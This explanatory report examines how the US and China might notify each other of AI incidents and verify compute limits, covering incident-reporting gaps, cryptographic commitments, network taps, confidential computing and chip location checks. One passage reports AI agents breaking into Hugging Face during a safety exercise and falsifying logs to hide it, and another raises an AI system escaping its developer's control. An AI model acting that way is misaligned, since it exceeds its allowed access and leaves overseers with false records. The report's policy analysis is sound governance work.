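Accidents are the hardest test of notification, because the government that should give the warning may be embarrassed by it. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments soon agreed on a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. Radiation crosses borders, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it, but other countries might have nothing to detect if an AI system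 escaped its developer's control inside a company's own network.

### What companies tell their own governments

A government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

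A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but they report to the state's emergency office. An official in Washington who is supposed to warn Beijing about an incident might therefore learn of it late, or from the news.

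China has national rules, but they were designed for other purposes. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt systems that companies use only internally. Separate rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. An AI agent that behaved dangerously inside a laboratory, without damaging a network or leaking data, might fall outside both sets of rules.

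Companies may not know everything their AI systems have done. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A company that trusted such logs could unknowingly send its government a badly inaccurate report.

These gaps make silence on the channel hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a serious AI incident in a given month. B's companies tell their government about 60 per cent of such incidents, and the government passes on half of those, so A hears about 30 per cent. After a month without a warning, A should put the chance of an unreported incident at

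(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 per cent.

The figure would fall to about 5 per cent if the companies reported everything but the government still passed on only half, and to about 1 per cent if each passed on 95 per cent of what they knew.

Better domestic laws would therefore not be enough, because B's government would still have reasons to keep quiet. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A rival could also learn what an AI system can do from a full account of how it escaped its controls.

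## Verifying compute and training so that both sides can check

State A can learn from satellite images that state B has enough chips for a very large training run, but not whether B carried one out. For both states to get the same answer and be able to check it, they would need recording devices inside each other's data centres and an agreed place to analyse the records. Engineers have working versions of some parts, but nobody has shown that a complete system would work against a government determined to defeat it.

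Most designs start with a limit on compute because compute is easier to measure than danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an ideal agreement might allow only AI systems with an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper uses compute thresholds instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and some dangerous research.

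### One training run, from the chips to the verdict

Suppose A and B agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each must declare any run above 10²⁵ FLOP in advance. B declares a run on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It expects them to work for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed, which comes to

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

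So far this is only a notification, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A technical secretariat that both states govern must now check whether B's declaration is true.

The secretariat first has inspectors confirm that the site has 20,000 chips. The count alone cannot show whether the site stayed within the limit, because the same chips would exceed it if they ran at 60 per cent of full speed. The secretariat also compares B's declared chips with the chipmakers' sales records. Few factories produce advanced chips, so their records provide an independent total that makes a false declaration much harder to maintain. China's factories would have to supply similar records as they produce more.

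Any chips missing from the total matter a great deal. With 10,000 undeclared chips of the same kind, B could exceed the limit in about 290 days. Real inventories have worse gaps than this:

- Buyers can be hard to identify even in legal sales. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Washington had cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to build servers with Nvidia chips, though its listed office in Beijing stood empty.
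- Smuggled chips can turn up without a known address. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Israeli security firm detected 32 of these chips, which American rules bar from export to China, but could not tell where they were.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", put it at less than half of one per cent, and said tens of millions of its processors were in service in approved countries. Half of one per cent of ten million is 50,000. If somebody connected 50,000 chips like B's, they could exceed the limit in about two months.

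Next, the secretariat needs records of what the declared chips did. An inspector can count launchers by sight, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips.

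B keeps the records and gives the secretariat only a cryptographic commitment to each one, a short string of characters calculated from the record. Nobody can work out the record from the string, but if B later changed a single number in the record, the string would no longer match. B therefore has to commit to its account of the run before it knows which parts the secretariat will check.

The secretariat then picks parts of the run at random. B brings those records to a secure computing centre with no outside connections, where computers confirm that they match the commitments, repeat that part of the training and compare the results. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and B has falsified 1 per cent of them. Checking 300 segments would catch at least one false one with a probability of

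1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95.

That is 3 per cent of the work, so a centre with 600 similar chips could keep up with B's 20,000.

Repeating the work can show that B did what it declared, but not that B did nothing else. Power meters can help detect undeclared work. If they showed that the chips ran at the same load for another 50 days, and if the extra work went into the same model, the total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the limit.

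Finally, the secretariat sends both governments the same signed report, which contains only the verdict, "within the limit" or "not within the limit". A never sees B's model, data or code. This is the third level of parity, equal access to conclusions only, so A's confidence depends on whether it has checked the devices and software that produced the verdict. The secretariat would probably also need a third answer, "could not determine". Otherwise, if a power meter broke, the secretariat would have to accuse B or clear B without good reason. It should also limit its verdict to the declared run, because 10,000 chips hidden elsewhere would not appear in these records.

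The checks have to happen during training. Daley points out that if a regime discovers a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery provides information but not a warning.

### Six layers of evidence

The designs differ in how much help they need from the state under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorted ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the state's permission, and those that need rules about the chips themselves. The methods that need no access are mostly intelligence work, so a system that produces shared results has to draw on the others.

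*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Verifiers have to establish that the declared work was as described, that known data centres did no other work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. The paper describes six layers of verification that could each provide evidence on all three points.

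| Layer | Who could check it | What is ready, and what is not |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips, which log what they do | Hardest for both sides to check, because one side may distrust the chip's supplier | Some features are already common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps between the chips | Both sides, if they examine the devices together | Nobody has a proven way to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
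| Sensors such as power meters, combined with repeating part of the work | Both sides, if they secure the sensors and the computers that analyse the data | Researchers still need tests that catch code and data designed to fool a partial repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | Investigators, by comparing a report with other evidence | Could start soon, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
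| Interviews with staff | Interviewers, by looking for inconsistencies | Could start soon, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Only the state that collected it, unless it shares its sources | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The agreement determines who receives the output. In the example, the first five layers would supply evidence to the joint secretariat, which would give the two governments only its verdict. The sixth layer, intelligence, is not a shared result because it goes to the government that collected it. A government could still pass a lead to the secretariat, as Acton recommends for nuclear inspections.

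Several layers of verification are better than one because a cheat has to evade them all. If network taps and power sensors each missed 30 per cent of violations, and their errors were independent, only 9 per cent of violations would escape both. But both may rely on the same kind of small trusted cluster to analyse the data, and a flaw in that cluster could make them fail together. OPEC's outside estimators have a similar problem because they consult one another before publishing.

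Repeating a calculation also might not give exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest, because computers round their results and chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. A dishonest developer could try to hide something within whatever difference the checkers allow. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation when a finished model is answering questions.

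They conclude that, until research makes substantial progress, someone could probably circumvent the three hardware layers. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but a plausible solution is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack. They want governments and companies to fund pilot projects and experts who try to break them.

### A data centre that both sides oversee

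*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes combining special-purpose recording hardware in ordinary data centres with one mutually verified data centre, where both states could inspect the machines and the code. The recording hardware makes the commitments, and the shared centre later checks the records against them. The main difference from Baker and colleagues' plan is that this one concentrates the sensitive analysis in a building that both sides have examined.

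Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make the problem difficult. They assumed that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work. Under these assumptions, they rated several kinds of agreement.

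| Agreement | Could states verify it now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on calculations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The training cap in the example belongs in the second row. The "yes" for five years from now is a forecast that depends on governments making the effort. Harack and colleagues do not claim that anyone has built the system.

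Confidential computing, an existing technology supported by Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, can provide part of this verification. It protects data while a chip is processing it and can produce an attestation, a signed record of the code that ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to one another.

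Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. Companies designed it for ordinary customers, and he would not rely on it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China, so he wants a separate, highly secure centre.

The centre would protect the verifying state's secrets too. To test whether B's model could help someone make a biological weapon, A might need questions that contain dangerous knowledge. If B saw the questions beforehand, it could also train the model to pass the test. In Harack's design, A's test runs on B's model inside the centre, and only the result leaves.

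Both states could check the code "down to the byte", as Harack puts it, and write it so that it keeps only the answer, which no human inspector can guarantee to do. The weak point is that B has to bring the records of its most valuable model into a building that A helps to run. A single security failure there could give A the whole model.

Chinese researchers have shown interest in similar ideas. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that a model's developer need not be the only one with records of what the model did. Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove facts to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data.

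Chinese and Western authors also collaborated on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026). They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. The other designs fit these labels fairly well.

- Oversight suggests people and institutions, such as auditors, interviewers and whistleblowers. Staff can start this work soonest, but each state has to trust their judgement and independence.
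- Proof suggests mathematical and computational checks, such as commitments and repeated calculations. Both states can check the method, and the output can be as narrow as one word.
- Infrastructure suggests equipment in chips and data centres. It can watch continuously, but both states have to be sure that nobody tampered with it during manufacture or installation.

Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and companies. The two countries' experts share a list of options, but their governments have not agreed on who would run any of them or receive the results.

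### Who receives the chip's location

The same signal can serve intelligence or shared verification, depending on who receives it. Chip-location checks, which American companies and lawmakers are already introducing, are a clear example.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location using the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. The chip therefore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays.

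The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Lawmakers introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required location checks within 180 days and then a study of further security measures.

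A sponsor of the bill and the chip industry's trade association disagreed about whether this was feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, the sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Neither source is neutral, since Foster wants the bill to pass and the association opposed it.

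The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved adding it to the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The measure would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventories.

On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software will help to confirm the identity and location of chips during American export-control inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, at most about 1 per cent of the tens of millions that Nvidia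 says are in service.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The code that collects the data is public, so anyone can inspect it, but China has no right to the findings. For the US government, the software is therefore closer to a source of intelligence than to shared verification, even though the chips' owners know about it. It also cannot show who is using a rented chip.

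China has objected to chip tracking from the start. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, meaning hidden features that might let outsiders track or control them. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Beijing also has a commercial motive, because distrust of Nvidia helps Chinese chipmakers. Beijing was slow to approve purchases of the more powerful H200, and Nvidia has since said that it no longer sells those chips to China.

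A and B could use the same signal for shared verification by applying it to chips in both countries, choosing the servers together and inspecting all the software. Each month, the secretariat would tell both governments how many registered chips had failed to respond from a declared site. It would leave out the addresses, because a full list of data centres could be used to plan an attack on them.

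B would still have reason to refuse if A also used the reports to cut off B's supply of chips. UNSCOM gave states reason to distrust inspections that also serve one government's own purposes, so an American tracking system designed to keep chips from China would be a poor starting point for a joint system, even if the technology worked well.

### Better analysis also reveals more

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies to all these designs, but Daley argues that AI makes it worse. Software that detects a prohibited training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of short reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of idle chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. B also has to consider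 what A might learn from the stored data years later, with better software.

Better monitoring could end an agreement, as an example with the earlier model's numbers shows. Suppose A's monitoring gives it a 50 per cent chance of catching B and also yields other information worth 0.6 in a future conflict. In the model, this deters B without tempting A to break the deal. A then buys software that gets more out of the same data. Its chance of catching B rises to 80 per cent, but the value of the other information doubles to 1.2, above the model's limit of about 1.11. A would now rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. B can foresee this and refuses the monitoring.

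Daley describes the likely result as a feedback loop:

1. B fears spying, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, A is less certain that B is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in A use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. To meet that standard, A asks for more access, which makes B more afraid of spying.

He calls his remedy filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and B should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Before using a device, the parties should test how much it reveals after many queries and when its output is combined with other sources. They should also limit how long anyone keeps the data.

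If the secretariat reported after every training run, even a one-word verdict would let A learn how many runs B had carried out and when each one ended. The secretariat could instead issue one report every three months covering all of B's runs. That would hide the timing, but a violation might then go unreported for almost three months, nearly as long as the run in the example. The secretariat could reduce this problem by reporting any violation as soon as it found one and otherwise keeping to the quarterly schedule.

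Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but says this does not prove that a whole system could resist a hostile state. He adds that filtering cannot control what A's intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He expects his remedies to slow the loop but not stop it.

The loop is a plausible warning, but no AI agreement has gone through it. The INF Treaty is a partial counterexample, since both governments accepted narrower inspections instead of demanding more and more access. Leaders who wanted an agreement could stop the loop at the third step by accepting some doubt.

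To make that easier, Daley suggests testing ways to cheat before an agreement is close. The parties would agree on the kinds of cheating to consider, let independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the results and margins of error but not the methods. An opponent could still say that the system was too weak, but would have to address a measured detection rate instead of calling every imaginable trick a fatal flaw.

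### Where the comparison with older treaties breaks down

The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for the physical side of AI. Large data centres need chips from a few suppliers, a lot of electricity and months of work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying this kind of AI development need not be harder than problems that nuclear treaties have successfully managed. That preparation includes secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information. The comparison is weaker for what developers do with the chips and for the models they produce.

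Unlike a limit on missile launchers, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what had once taken eight times as much. To keep the same level of performance out of reach, A and B would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. About 2,500 of the chips in the example could perform that many operations in 145 days, using only 3.5 megawatts.

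Developers can also spread a run across several sites. If B divided its declared run equally among ten data centres, each would perform 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. The threshold would therefore have to apply to the total computation for a model across all sites, including those in other countries. Harack and colleagues expect that verification would have to cover both small and large data centres. That would mean more inspections, more companies with secrets to protect and more opportunities for mistakes.

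A finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute during inference, the stage when it produces an answer. Daley says this can add new capabilities without another training run. A limit on training would not cover these gains.

Verifiers could respond by checking what a data centre is running as well as what it trains. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists, as one possible finding, that the model in use is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. This would address the real concern more directly than counting operations. It would also require constantly monitoring the chips that serve customers and do secret government work, so B would have more to lose from a leak.

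Models are much easier to copy than weapons. Inspectors can watch B destroy ten excess launchers, but if they find a prohibited model, B can delete it in front of them and keep a copy on a disk elsewhere. A state could also steal a powerful model through spying or hacking, or use distillation to get some of the same abilities with much less compute. The secretariat might then correctly report that every training run was within the limit while a state used a model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

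More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a very large run is visible and produces evidence before the model is complete. He treats high training compute as a reason for a warning, not as a measure of capability, and expects governments to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

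### Why the leader might not join

A state that is ahead in AI may not want its rival to have a reliable warning. Suppose racing is worth 10 to the leader if its lead becomes permanent and 2 if it does not, while mutual monitoring is worth 4. The leader would prefer monitoring only if it thought the chance of a permanent lead was below one in four. A state that is behind would want the warning more, but it cannot create a shared result alone.

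According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. US officials who focus on computing power may expect their country's lead to grow, while those who focus on the six-month gap may doubt that the lead will last and see more value in a warning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still believe that China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes this partly to anxiety about China's other strengths, many of which do not determine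 who has the best models.

If Qian is right, an accurate shared count of training runs might do little to reassure Washington, because its fear is not based mainly on the number of runs. A count could still rule out one possibility Washington fears, that China has secretly trained a far larger model than anybody else. After the surprise over DeepSeek in 2025, that assurance would have some value to an American government undecided about an agreement.

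Governments can prepare even if the leader is not ready to join. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with an incomplete system whose managers have the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want a stronger one. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The seismologists had two decades to practise together before the test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that, and suggests short rounds of tests that could begin as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
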